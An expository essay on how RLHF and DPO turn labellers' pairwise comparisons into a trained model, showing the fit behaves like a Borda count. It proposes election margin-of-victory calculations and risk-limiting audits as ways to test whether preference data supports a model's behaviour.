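# Does Human Preference Data Support a Trained Model's Behaviour? Election Margins and Audits as Tests

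## How comparisons become a trained model, and what it means for data to support the result

Language models first learn to predict text from very large collections of it. After that stage, a model tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further. Much of this further training uses comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Methods that use these records are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the comparisons, called labellers, often disagree with one another. A fitting procedure nevertheless reduces all their comparisons to one score per answer, and training then moves the model towards answers with high scores.

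Elections, like preference training, turn many people's rankings into one outcome. Election specialists can calculate the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for a different candidate to win, and they can check a reported result against a random sample of the ballots. Whether either method could work for preference data depends on how labellers' comparisons come to affect the model's behaviour.

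Comparisons shape only part of what a modern model does. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training into three kinds: instruction tuning, which teaches the format of a helpful reply; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. RLHF is the main method of preference tuning. According to Lambert, it mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability.

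### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The developer gives a prompt to a model that already follows instructions (the starting model) and draws two or more answers, which a labeller then judges. Interfaces differ widely in what the labeller can enter. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the book, an early interface for Anthropic's Claude models offered an eight-point scale with no tie. Others allow a tie, or take only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Almost everyone then reduces the entries to "chosen" and "rejected", so "much better" and "barely better" become the same record. Some labellers rank longer lists. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each of these rankings gives 6 to 36 comparisons.

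A comparison therefore has three parts: a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The developer uses these to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives every answer a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

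Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer about 73% of the wins, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

the sum, over all comparisons, of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

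A comparison that the scores already predict with confidence adds almost nothing to this sum. One that they get badly wrong adds a lot.

The scores then have to change the model. Write π(y | x) for the policy, which is the trained model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and π₀ for the starting model viewed the same way. Training looks for the policy that maximises

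average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another and is zero when they coincide. It's there because the reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of answer the labellers saw. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call β the tilt strength: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts and the harder training pushes towards high scores. The best policy has a simple form:

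π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

This follows from rearranging the objective, which equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and this tilted distribution. The objective is therefore highest when the two are the same. The tilted distribution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

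Getting there by reinforcement learning is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Turn the formula round and the score becomes a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. What's left is a loss that the developer can minimise directly over policies, in a single stage:

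−log σ( (1/β) · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − (1/β) · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' notation, β is the strength of the pull back to the starting model, so it is the inverse of the tilt strength. Their analysis of the training step shows that a comparison gets more weight the more strongly the current model's ranking of the two answers disagrees with the label. A mislabelled record that contradicts the rest of the data therefore affects the model more than the correct records around it.

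### Why the fit is a Borda count

When people perceive the same underlying quality with some noise, fitting scores to their comparisons estimates that quality by averaging out the noise. When people want different things, the fit also combines their conflicting preferences into one ranking. Under ideal conditions, that ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century that ranks options by how often they win pairwise comparisons against all the others.

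The proof takes a few lines. Fix one prompt and a finite list of answers. Suppose every pair gets the same number of comparisons, and suppose the reward model is unconstrained, meaning it can give each answer any score at all without affecting the others. Let p(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y won. Raising r(y) a little changes the loss at a rate proportional to

the sum, over every rival z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)

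At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The actual wins, summed over all rivals, are its Borda score. Now add ½ to both sides, which is what σ gives when an answer meets itself:

Borda(y) + ½ = f(r(y)), where f(t) = the sum, over every answer z including y, of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every answer, and it always increases with t because each of its terms does. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

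The loss has no minimum if one answer wins every comparison it takes part in, because the loss keeps falling as that answer's score goes to infinity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and the ranking result still holds. They brought the theorem to RLHF, but Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

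Siththaranjan and colleagues had hidden context in mind, which is anything that influenced a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, and the few who needed the information lose a great deal. This result comes entirely from aggregating the labels, none of which is mistaken.

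### A hundred labellers and three answers

A small example shows the rule at work. A hundred labellers each rank three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt.

| Ranking, best to worst | Labellers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 37 |
| A, C, B | 15 |
| B, A, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 40 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

Each ranking yields three comparisons, for 300 in all. An answer's Borda total is the number of comparisons it wins: 107 for A (52 + 55), 128 for B (48 + 80) and 65 for C (45 + 20). Solving the equations from the proof gives fitted scores of about 0.88 for B, 0.59 for A and 0 for C.

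| Pair | Recorded wins | Wins the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52–48 | 43–57 |
| A against C | 55–45 | 64–36 |
| B against C | 80–20 | 71–29 |

So the reward model puts B first. Yet a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C, which makes A a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head to head. More than half of the labellers even rank A first. B comes out ahead because only 15 labellers put it last, against 45 for A, and its 80 wins over C count as much as any other 80 wins. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count generally favours answers that few people object to, and critics of the rule complain that such answers are often bland. Whether A or B should win, the 300 comparisons don't settle it without a rule for combining them.

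The middle row of the table also shows that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the data exactly. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 52 to 48 and B beats C at 4 to 1, then A should beat C about 81 times in 100, but the labellers chose A only 55 times. No set of scores can reproduce all three counts. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that in such cases the fit returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the recorded choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

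Policy training then enlarges the gap. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. At a tilt strength of 1, the ideal trained model gives B 46% of the time, A 35% and C 19%. At a tilt strength of 10, it gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%, even though the split was 52–48 in favour of A. The theorem guarantees only the order of the answers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, overstates the result when it says that DPO raises answers in proportion to their Borda scores. B's Borda total is only a fifth larger than A's, but at a tilt strength of 10 its probability is nearly nineteen times as large.

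### Where the equivalence breaks

Weighting pairs by frequency can change which answer wins, even if every labeller's opinion stays the same. If A is compared with B more than 6.25 times as often as either is compared with C, A's fitted score overtakes B's. A developer can create this imbalance unintentionally by comparing random pairs of the starting model's answers, if the model produces A and B equally often and C less than about 7% of the time. How often the model produces C, which only five labellers like best, therefore determines whether A or B wins.

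In that case the result is still a kind of Borda count, with rivals weighted by how often the starting model produces them. With less regular sampling, the result may not correspond to a Borda count at all. The Stanford chapter mentions collection pipelines that pick out longer or more controversial answers, and cases where different groups of labellers judge different pairs. Xiao and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia with the original counterexample, in which uneven comparison counts make the fitted ranking differ from the majority's.

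Restricting the reward model also breaks the link, and every practical reward model is restricted because the same parameters have to score all answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends this result to polynomials and small neural networks.

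Developers sometimes change the voting rule before the fit starts. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label. The fit then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is Copeland's rule, another classical voting rule. In the example, A comes first because it beats two rivals, while B beats one and C beats none. The same hundred people, with the same opinions, produce the opposite result because of a preprocessing step that a developer might well describe as noise removal.

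Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works as well as it does partly because usually only one labeller judges each pair. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and the fit puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. This is true of the recorded labels, but the winner in those labels may not be the answer that a majority of labellers prefers to each rival. If we draw one labeller at random for each of the three pairs in the example, B wins both of its contests 38% of the time, A wins both of its own 29% of the time, C does so 9% of the time, and the remaining 24% of draws give a cycle with no winner. B is therefore still more likely to come first than A, even though a majority of the hundred prefers A to each rival.

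### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose the developer now announces that human preference data supports the model's tendency to give answers like B. That sentence contains four separate claims, which need different evidence.

*The computation was right.* This claim means that the scores and the policy are what this procedure should produce from these records. Anyone can check the example by hand. To check a real reward model, an outsider would need the records, the code and every preprocessing step, including any majority vote. According to Lambert's lecture, very few open models come with complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The claim also assumes a rule for turning the records into a result. Election law sets that rule before anyone votes, whereas in training the loss function and the sampling of pairs set it, often without anyone having thought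 of them as a choice of voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences is implicitly a voting rule.

*The records are right.* Each stored comparison matches what a labeller entered, and nobody has added or dropped any. A click on an eight-point scale often passes through an outside vendor, a conversion and some filtering before it becomes a line in a training file. Suppose a script swapped "chosen" and "rejected" for the comparisons between B and C. The count of 80–20 would become 20–80, the Borda totals would be 107 for A, 68 for B and 125 for C, and the reward model would put C first. The fit would run as smoothly as before, and rerunning the computation on the stored file would reproduce the error exactly.

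*The labels reflect what people prefer.* This can be false even if the file records every click correctly. People sometimes choose out of habit, fatigue or strategy, and an observer can then learn little from the choice about what they want. The Stanford chapter calls this the inversion problem. Labellers also follow instructions, and may be told to judge by something other than their own opinion. One Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues examine combines comparisons by labellers looking for helpful answers with comparisons by labellers looking for harmless ones. Each comparison records a judgment made under instructions, which may or may not also be a preference held by the labeller or by someone else.

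A trained model's behaviour does not depend on the labels alone. The closed-form policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, so a behaviour can owe more to the starting model than to any labeller. If the starting model gave A nineteen times as often as B, then even at a tilt strength of 10 the trained model would give the two about equally often, despite B's higher score. Other training stages also affect behaviour. Users mostly bring prompts that no labeller ever saw, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model has to carry over to new answers, new prompts and a wider population than the labellers. Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited, partly because companies keep the process closed.

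Any one of these claims can fail while the other three hold, so the word "support" needs to be used carefully. In the example, the computation is correct by construction. The margin between A and B is narrow among the labellers and wider in Borda points. A developer who reports only that "the data favoured B" discloses neither margin to the public.

Views differ on what to do about this. One proposal is to measure a margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots, labellers or comparisons whose change would alter the outcome. Another is to adapt the election audit by checking a random sample of records against what labellers really chose. A statistical objection to these proposals is that labelling errors largely cancel out. An economic objection is that the interests of labellers and collectors matter more than any margin. A more basic objection is that many labels are not preferences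 in the first place.

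## The case for measuring a margin: how elections count the ballots that would change the winner

Every large collection of ballots contains mistakes, and people can often estimate how many without knowing which ballots are affected. After the 2013 Australian federal election, the electoral commission investigated almost 19,000 instances of multiple voting. Each polling station kept its own paper list of voters, so a person could vote at several, and nobody could identify the extra ballots afterwards. Officials can instead calculate the smallest number of ballots whose removal would change the winner, as Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015) describe in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*. If fewer ballots than that are in doubt, the result stands and nobody has to find them.

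The same reasoning works for any procedure that turns many inputs into one outcome. It requires no assumptions about how the errors arose, so they may be accidents or the work of one dishonest clerk. But a margin is a pessimistic measure, because it counts the errors that would do the most damage, and errors scattered at random usually do much less. A margin smaller than the number of errors therefore doesn't show whether they changed the outcome.

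If a faulty script had reversed ten of the hundred labellers' 300 comparisons of A, B and C, B would still come first in the corrected data, whichever ten they were. If the script had reversed eleven, B might have come first only because of the errors.

### A definition, and two rules that make it easy

Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, gives the standard definition. Let P be the list of votes and r the voting rule. Then

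MoV(P, r) = the smallest k such that changing k votes in P, and leaving the others alone, changes the winner under r

A vote here is one person's complete ranking, and changing it means replacing it with any other ranking. Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first choices wins. The margin is then half the leader's lead, rounded up, because moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by two.

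The margin is nearly as easy to compute under the Borda count. For each rival to the current winner, the method sorts the votes by how strongly they favour the winner over that rival. It then replaces votes from the top of the list with ones that put the rival first and the winner last, until the rival catches up. Each vote adds a fixed amount to the gap between the two, whatever the other votes contain, so no other choice of votes can close the gap faster. The margin is the smallest number of replacements needed for any rival.

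In the example, B has 128 points and A has 107, a gap of 21. The votes to change first are the 40 that rank B, C, A. Replacing one of them with A, C, B takes two points from B and gives two to A, which closes the gap by four. After five replacements B still leads by 118 to 117, but a sixth puts A ahead by 119 to 116, so the margin is 6 labellers out of 100.

Most preference datasets, though, consist of separate comparisons, and any one of them may be wrong independently of the others. Reversing a comparison that B won against A cuts B's lead by two, and no other reversal cuts it by more than one. Eleven reversals of B's wins against A put A ahead 118 to 117, so the margin is also 11 comparisons out of 300.

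The two kinds of change would look different to someone checking the file. Only eight of the labellers who prefer B to A rank the two next to each other. For the other 40, reversing only the comparison between A and B makes their three comparisons circular (B over C, C over A, A over B). At least three of the eleven reversals would therefore leave a circle, which a developer could search for if it had kept the labellers' identities. Six labellers who changed their whole ranking would leave no circles.

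### Why instant-runoff margins are hard

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) also starts from rankings, but it counts in rounds. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest ballots and transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. Australia elects its lower houses this way. The last-round margin is half the gap between the final two candidates' tallies, rounded up. Many jurisdictions automatically hold a recount when this margin is small.

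The last round can make an election look less close than it was. In the New South Wales seat of Balmain in 2011, three candidates remained in the second-last round: the Liberal with 15,293 votes, the Green with 14,584 and Labor with 13,809. Labor was eliminated, about a third of its ballots passed to the Green and a tenth to the Liberal, and the Green won by 19,141 to 16,664. Changing that last-round result would have required 1,239 ballots to switch from the Green to the Liberal. But the Green had survived the previous round by only 775 votes, so moving 388 ballots from the Green to Labor would have eliminated the eventual winner.

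A change in an early round can therefore alter every later round, so sorting the votes does not reveal the smallest change that would alter the winner. Xia proved that even deciding whether the IRV margin is exactly one ballot is NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of that kind in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, strengthened the result by showing that, with n voters, it is NP-hard even to find an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor slightly smaller than n. Since every margin lies between 1 and n, this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

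In *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011) see this as a reason to prefer some voting rules to others. They propose adding ease of auditing, and specifically ease of computing the margin, to the traditional criteria for choosing a rule. The Borda count does well by that standard.

The hardness results concern the worst case, with any number of candidates. Real elections have turned out to be much more manageable.

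### How the exact computation works

Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, devised the basic method, and Blom and colleagues made it fast. Both groups use this small election among four candidates:

| Ranking, best to worst | Ballots |
|---|---|
| W, Y, X, Z | 40 |
| X, Y, W, Z | 21 |
| Y, W, X, Z | 10 |
| Y, W, Z | 10 |
| Z, X, Y, W | 5 |

Z is eliminated first, and its five ballots go to X, raising X's total from 21 to 26. Y is eliminated next, and all 20 of its ballots go to W. W then beats X by 60 to 26, for a last-round margin of 17.

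The method finds the true margin by considering the orders in which the candidates could have been eliminated. There are 24 orders, and 18 of them elect someone other than W. For any complete order, a linear program (a standard optimisation technique) finds the fewest ballots that would have to change for each candidate to have the lowest tally in the round that eliminates them. The smallest of the 18 answers is the margin. With 36 candidates, as in the 2013 race for mayor of Minneapolis, there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ orders, so the method has to discard nearly all of them without examining them individually.

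It does this by building the elimination orders backwards from the last survivor and putting a lower bound on the number of ballots that must change to produce each partial order. For X to win, W must be eliminated at some point, and W never has fewer than its 40 first choices. Only 26 ballots rank X above W, so X cannot have more than 26 while W is still in. Closing that gap takes at least (40 − 26)/2 = 7 changed ballots, so every order that ends with X requires at least 7.

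For Y the same test gives zero, because 46 ballots rank Y above W. The search follows the branch with the lowest number, so it looks at Y next. If W and Y are the last two, X must be eliminated before them. X has 21 first choices and only 20 ballots prefer Y to both W and X, so at least one ballot must change. One complete elimination order on that branch is Z, then X, then W, and the linear program shows that it requires changing three ballots. Changing three of Z's five ballots to "Z, Y" brings X and Y level on 23. If X loses the tie, all 23 of its ballots go to Y, who beats W by 46 to 40.

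No other branch has a bound below 3, so the search ends. The true margin is 3 ballots, compared with 17 in the last round. Magrino and colleagues' version solves 20 linear programs to find this, and Blom and colleagues' version solves 5. Both count a tie as enough to change the winner, assuming that whoever alters the ballots can also choose how the tie breaks. If that assumption is too generous, it can only make the margin slightly too small.

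The new version saves far more computation on real data. Blom and colleagues ran both versions on 29 American elections, with a 12-hour limit for each. The older version did not finish on the 2007 San Francisco mayoral race, which had 18 candidates. The new one took 1.3 seconds, and its slowest case, the 2014 Oakland mayoral race, took about five seconds. In 26 of the 29 elections, the true margin equalled the last-round margin. The largest relative gap was in Aspen's 2009 city council election, where the last-round margin was 162 and the true margin was 35, out of 2,544 ballots.

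Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections*, applied the method to every seat in the 2015 New South Wales election. The last-round margin differed from the true margin in only five seats, but in Lismore the last-round margin was 1,173 votes and the true margin was 209. They then added up the margins of the eight closest seats that the governing coalition had won, since losing eight would have cost it its majority. The total was 10,398 votes, about 0.23% of the 4.56 million cast, even though the coalition had led Labor by 46% to 34% in first preferences.

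### Lower bounds when the exact answer is out of reach

Margins are harder still to compute in elections that fill several seats at once. Under the single transferable vote (STV), a candidate who reaches a set quota wins a seat, and that candidate's ballots then pass on at a reduced value that reflects the surplus over the quota. The search for the margin can start from the last round in IRV because the tallies depend only on which candidates are gone. STV tallies also depend on the order in which candidates are elected and eliminated, so the search has to start from the first round, and the optimisation is no longer linear.

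Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins*, therefore settle for a range that contains the margin. The upper end is the size of a known set of ballot changes that would change the winner. The lower end comes with a proof that changing fewer ballots than that could not. If the two ends meet, the margin is exact. In Glasgow's Springburn ward, the older method had proved a lower bound of 400 ballots when it reached its three-hour limit. The best new variant proved a lower bound of 528 in about 70 minutes, which matched the upper bound.

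Other cases remain wide open. For the Australian Capital Territory's two Senate seats in 2016, the lower bound rose from 42 ballots to 9,147, with an upper bound of 18,835. For the same territory in 2022 the best lower bound was 57 and the upper bound 11,078. An official who learned of 500 lost ballots could dismiss them in the first case. In the second, three hours of computing would not settle whether they mattered. (Both figures assume Scotland's way of transferring surpluses, which differs from Australia's.)

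### One set of labels, several margins

The hundred labellers supplied complete rankings, so IRV can also be used to count them. A has 52 first choices, B has 43 and C has 5. C is eliminated, its ballots pass to B, and A wins by 52 to 48. If three labellers moved B from below A to first place, B would win by 51 to 49. Two would be enough under the convention that only a tie is needed. The table gives the number needed for another answer to win outright.

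| Rule | Winner | Kind of change | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit (Borda count) | B | Comparisons reversed | 11 of 300 |
| Bradley–Terry fit (Borda count) | B | Comparisons deleted, or added | 22 |
| Bradley–Terry fit (Borda count) | B | Labellers changing their whole ranking | 6 of 100 |
| Bradley–Terry fit (Borda count) | B | Labellers removed, or added | 11 |
| Majority vote on each pair, then the fit | A | Comparisons reversed before the vote | 3 of 300 |
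| Majority vote on each pair, then the fit | A | Majority labels reversed after the vote | 1 of 3 |
| IRV | A | Labellers changing their whole ranking | 3 of 100 |
| Plurality | A | Labellers changing their whole ranking | 5 of 100 |

Changing the winner takes about twice as many deletions or additions as reversals, because a reversal takes a win from one answer and gives it to the other. Blom and colleagues also distinguish between these changes for ballots, using the addition margin for lost ballots and the deletion margin for double voting. For preference data, the relevant count is reversals if a script swaps "chosen" and "rejected", and deletions if a filter drops records.

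The majority vote makes the most striking difference. It reduces 300 comparisons to three labels, and reversing only the label for A against B puts B first.

So no single number measures how close these labellers came to a different result. A margin depends on both the data and the rule, and it needs a unit. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots in which the Borda count elects C, IRV elects A, and a third rule called ranked pairs elects B. Under each rule, changing one ballot could change the winner. Switching between the rules also changes the winner, even if every ballot stays the same.

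It can also matter who would win instead. Blom, Stuckey and Teague compute the margin towards any rival and the margin towards a chosen set of rivals. In the seat of Sydney, electing an independent instead of the winner would have taken 2,864 changed votes, and electing Labor would have taken 5,583. For the three answers, putting A first takes 11 reversed comparisons and putting C first takes 36. If A is a harmless alternative to B and C gives dangerous advice, the developer has more reason to care about the margin of 36 towards C.

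More labels do not always make the result safer. Xia showed that when voters are drawn independently from one population, in which every ranking has some chance of appearing, the margin typically grows in proportion to the number of votes if the population clearly favours one option, but only with the square root of that number if the population is evenly balanced between options. In the balanced case, a hundred times as many votes give ten times the margin, so the margin as a share of the votes falls to a tenth of what it was. The result covers a large class of voting rules, including Borda and IRV.

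Hillebrand and colleagues use the margin to measure how much deliberate noise an election can tolerate. They study systems in which each voter protects their privacy by randomly scrambling their own ballot before sending it. Even under plurality, these systems can reliably recover the true winner only if the margin is at least roughly on the order of the square root of the number of voters.

### Preference training as an election

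The case for applying these tools to language models rests on a larger programme that treats preference training as a problem in social choice, the mathematical theory of collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues set out its agenda after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Developers who combine people's judgments already decide who takes part, what they choose between, what form their input takes and how to combine it. Voting theorists have studied these questions for decades. Conitzer and colleagues argue that ad hoc answers risk producing systems that represent people badly and marginalise some groups. They expect better answers to lead to fairer systems, more accurate feedback on factual questions and wider public acceptance.

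Two years on, the programme has produced methods as well as arguments. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, construct training losses whose ideal solutions match different classical voting rules, so a developer can choose the rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues survey Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, without using a single score. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) studies Nash learning alongside DPO.

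Each new rule has its own margin. With the hundred labellers, Nash learning with no penalty for moving away from the starting model would give A every time, because A beats both rivals head to head. If three of the labellers who prefer A to B reversed that preference, it would give B every time.

Election margins depend on a fixed list of candidates, a known set of ballots and a published counting rule. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared the two settings point by point:

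| | Election | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Fixed and finite | Samples from an endless but structured space of prompts and answers |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | Labellers who may not represent the population and who each compare a few answers |
| Goal | One winner, or a few | A score for any answer, including answers nobody has judged |
| Test of success | Voting axioms, or the benefit lost by electing the wrong option | Accuracy or usefulness across all possible prompts and answers |

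Dai and Fleisig still think voting theory is useful here, provided that researchers adapt its definitions. The differences affect margins in particular ways.

The winner can depend on which answers are on the list. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Suppose the developer adds a clumsier paraphrase of A to the three answers. Every labeller ranks it right next to A, and 70 of the hundred put it just below. A gains 70 wins over its paraphrase while B gains only 48, so A overtakes B by 177 to 176. The margin was 11 comparisons, but the result changed without any labeller reversing a judgement about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity. The list of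 answers can also change during training because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, the model changes while the developer is still collecting data.

Preference data also differs from ballots. Each voter in an election casts one ballot, but a prolific labeller may supply thousands of comparisons, so one labeller can account for a margin of thousands. Separate comparisons may also hold too little information for some rules. IRV, for example, needs each person's first choice among the surviving options, which can't be worked out from pairwise totals. Halpern and colleagues report a similar limit. With one comparison per labeller, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly into two camps with strong feelings.

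Because the goal is to score every answer, other outcomes besides a changed winner are worth counting. Dai and Fleisig suggest that very small differences in score may not matter, and they rewrite several voting axioms so that they apply only to differences above a chosen threshold. Measuring a margin for a reward model similarly requires first choosing which change in the scores matters. The margin could count the comparisons that would reverse the order of two particular answers, or those that would move a harmful answer's score above a limit.

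The counting rule causes the most trouble in practice. The shortcut for Borda works because each vote adds a fixed amount to the gap, so it carries over exactly only in the ideal case where fitting the reward model amounts to a Borda count. In a practical reward model, every comparison affects the same shared parameters, so the effect of reversing one depends on all the others. Calculating an exact margin would in principle mean refitting the model for every possible set of changes, so researchers have to approximate it for real preference data.

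Even there, the calculation starts from the recorded votes. Xia's definition also takes the electronic votes as given, although voting machines can record votes wrongly. Election officials check for such errors separately by comparing a sample of the electronic votes with paper ballots. The larger the margin, the fewer ballots they need to check.

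## The case for auditing: how a random sample confirms an election result, and what it could confirm in preference data

A margin of victory gives the number of errors that could have changed a result, but officials have to examine ballots to find out whether that many were made. They rarely need to examine many. On 4 December 2026, specialists from Ball State University examined 61 of the nearly 43,000 ballots from an election in Monroe County, Indiana. *Monroe County's election results pass audit* (Askins, 2026) reports that the procedure had at least a 99% chance of detecting a wrong outcome in each of three races.

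A sample this small can be enough because the audit only has to rule out enough errors to change the winner, not estimate the exact tallies. In a race with a comfortable margin, changing the winner would take so many errors that a few dozen ballots would very probably include one.

### The risk limit, and two ways of sampling

Ek, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections*, define a risk-limiting audit as any procedure with a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a reported outcome that is wrong. The risk limit, written α, is the largest chance that a wrong outcome survives. With a limit of 5%, a wrong winner has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting through. (That is not the same as a 95% chance that a confirmed winner is right, which would also depend on how often reported winners are wrong in the first place.)

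The audit continues until the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner or officials have counted every ballot by hand. If the full hand count gives a different winner, it replaces the reported result. An unlucky sample can therefore make officials do a lot of unnecessary work, but it cannot unseat the rightful winner.

Ballot polling, the simplest kind of audit, uses only the paper ballots. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, describe a standard version called BRAVO. In a two-candidate race where the reported winner has a share s of the votes, the auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 2s for each sampled ballot for the reported winner and by 2(1 − s) for each one for the loser. They stop and confirm the result if the number reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit. For a 5% risk limit, that threshold is 20.

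For a reported 55–45 result, the two factors are 1.1 and 0.9. If the race was a tie, the factors are equally likely and average 1, so the running number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller. The bound holds no matter how often the auditors check the number, so they can check it after every ballot.

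When the reported result is correct, the average number of ballots needed is approximately

[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [p_w ln(2s) + p_l ln(2 − 2s)]

Here p_w and p_l are the winner's and the loser's shares of all ballots, and s = p_w / (p_w + p_l).

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, but it requires a voting system that stores an electronic record of each ballot and can match that record to the paper. The auditors draw ballots at random and check each one against its record. Suppose the winner's recorded lead is a fraction m of all ballots. One wrong record can distort the lead by at most two votes, so if the winner really lost, at least m/2 of the records must be wrong. The chance that n random draws would all match is then at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. For that to be no more than α, n must be at least

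ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − m/2), or roughly 2 ln(1/α) / m

If the auditors find a discrepancy, they usually have to draw more ballots. The table gives both sample sizes at a 5% risk limit for an electorate much larger than the sample.

| Result | Paper ballots alone, on average | Comparison with records, if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 153 | 29 |
| 55–45 | 608 | 59 |
| 52–48 | about 3,770 | 149 |
| 51–49 | about 15,000 | 299 |

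Halving the lead doubles the number of ballots that a comparison audit must check and quadruples the number for a ballot-polling audit. The size of the electorate hardly affects either number until the sample becomes a noticeable part of the electorate.

Colorado has required these audits since 2017, and Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws* notes that every county that conducts them uses the comparison method. The following samples come from Boulder County's *2023 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023) and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2025) and *Weld County Audit Report* (2025). All three counties used a 3% risk limit.

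| Contest | Lead as a share of all ballot cards | Minimum from the formula | Cards examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder ballot question 302 | 6.08% | 114 | 123 |
| Larimer ballot issue 1A | 3.59% | 194 | 208 |
| Greeley mayor (Weld County) | 3.10% | 225 | 241 |

None of the three counties found a discrepancy in the audited contests. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025) reports that the state's audits have never found a discrepancy caused by the voting system failing to work as intended.

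### Turning a ranked-choice result into simple claims

Both methods compare one candidate's total with another's. A ranked-choice result depends on a sequence of such comparisons, and for a long time auditors had no efficient way to check it. The solution was to audit a few simple claims about the ballots, called assertions, instead of the sequence. The assertions are chosen so that, if all of them are true, the reported winner must have won.

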